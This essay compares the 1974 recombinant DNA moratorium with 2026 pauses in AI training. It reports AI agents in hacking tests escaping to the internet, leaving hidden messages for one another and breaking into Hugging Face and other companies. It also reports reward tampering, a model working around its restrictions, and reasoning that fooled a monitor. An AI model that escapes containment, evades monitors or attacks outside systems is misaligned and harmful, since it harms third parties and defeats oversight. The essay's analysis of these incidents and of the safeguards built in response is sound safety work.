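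In 1974, biologists paused two types of experiment while the rest of molecular biology carried on. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment that used it. One added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally carry them. The other inserted DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. People usually associate the moratorium with a conference held the following year at Asilomar, in California.

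As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the halt. After seven months, about 140 people met at Asilomar and replaced it with precautions that depended on an experiment's risk. Laboratories had to contain riskier experiments more securely, and some experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The conference still advised against the most dangerous work. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

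The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for a pause in research. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 open letter on AI, its organisers named experiments that any biologist could recognise and had a practical idea of what should replace the halt. They planned to rely on secure laboratories and on weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them, and nobody has an equivalent for AI. Biologists already knew how to keep dangerous germs inside a building. The weakened bacteria were new, but Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama produced a usable strain in little more than a year.

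The scientists also had much less to lose than a frontier AI developer, which could lose customers and investors to a rival a few months behind if it stopped. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in April 1976, after the moratorium had ended. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the guidelines by withholding money.

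Asilomar also doesn't show whether the pause made anyone safer. The experiments turned out to be mostly harmless, so the precautions were never tested against the disaster they were meant to prevent. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, later regretted it. The episode does support halting a particular dangerous activity until better containment is ready, which is close to what two AI companies tried in 2026.

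### The incidents of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for answers.

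OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

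Other developers then found incidents of their own. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and later found a fourth case, from January. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that Meta's Muse got into another company's systems and that Google's Gemini got into three, also during hacking tests. In Anthropic's four cases and Meta's, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out.

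A company can fix an operational fault such as an open internet connection in weeks, but why a model attacks a real company once it gets online is a research question. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers reran the case with clearer evidence, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

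### What the companies stopped

Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's response in August as the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. But OpenAI had already suspended internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model worked around its restrictions. Anthropic had also frozen part of its training process in the spring.

| Company and date | Trigger | Scope | Length | What changed | Who checked |
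|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks appeared faster than staff could vet them | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month | Rebuilt the system; flagged over 10% of the tasks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, July and August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation; much wider monitoring | METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour in the attack |
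| Anthropic, August | Its models' unauthorised actions in tests | Hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Monitoring that blocks escape attempts; rules for outside testers | Anthropic; METR later agreed to investigate the incidents |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Patched software; tighter network limits | OpenAI, using its own AI agents |
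| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced at the time | Not announced at the time | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard of its own | First stage of training its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training, to January | More safety staff; isolated computers for sensitive models | METR evaluates its practices; Anthropic decides when to resume |

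Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a developer gives a model tasks and rewards it for succeeding. Models also learn to cheat at this stage if cheating earns the reward.

OpenAI's summer pause began right after the attack, when the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would also stop any internal activity that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause on 18 August, when much of the work on Astra was still on hold until safer computers were ready. The largest run restarted ten days later, while some smaller experimental runs remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Path to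 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's September pause, which began after a research model used a configuration error to get online, has also ended. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

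Anthropic's delay is the longest of these halts to training and the only one that did not follow an incident. Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new investors were watching the company closely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that he called the delays to new models costly.

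These decisions counter the common objection that a commercial developer in a close race can never risk stopping. Two such developers have stopped repeatedly, though none of the stops was complete. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei admitted Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for part of the delay. This is a small example of the overhang, as six weeks builds up only about a 1.3-fold increase.

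### Whether the changes worked

OpenAI's best evidence that a short pause can improve safety involves software it already had, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI was not running this software on the July tests, but it later calculated that the present version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A short pause produced a real gain here because the science already existed and engineers needed time to install the software.

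OpenAI also built a test from the hardest July tasks, with tempting targets outside the assignment. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after them in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. A model may recognise such a test, so the result is not decisive, and later events were less encouraging. The September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI then repaired the environment and set its own agents to attack it, and they again found ways out to the internet. It fixed these too, and said it had found no easy route that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. By the end of the month it had shelved GPT-6.1, the next version of Astra.

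Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

Anthropic's results are also mixed. In a simulation of the worst Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still high. Anthropic suspects that better training tasks explain the improvement, though it found no single cause for the original fault. If it is right, the April freeze, when it cleaned up those tasks, may have helped, as may ordinary safety work done while training continued. Anthropic also found that one of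 its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

An Anthropic experiment suggests how researchers could use a longer pause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model did nothing comparable before this training. Existing models are capable enough for such work, so it could continue while larger training runs were on hold. This supports Amodei's view that extra time is worth more now than in 2023.

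No company has shown that rivals will stop together. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training, but each was responding to its own incidents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that month that it was time to start building tools to coordinate such pauses across laboratories and countries.

Competition also affects how long a company will wait on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic waits 14 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors, rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year if the rest of the work took no time. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, and Amodei has said it will also extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January, a judgement that no outsider can overrule.
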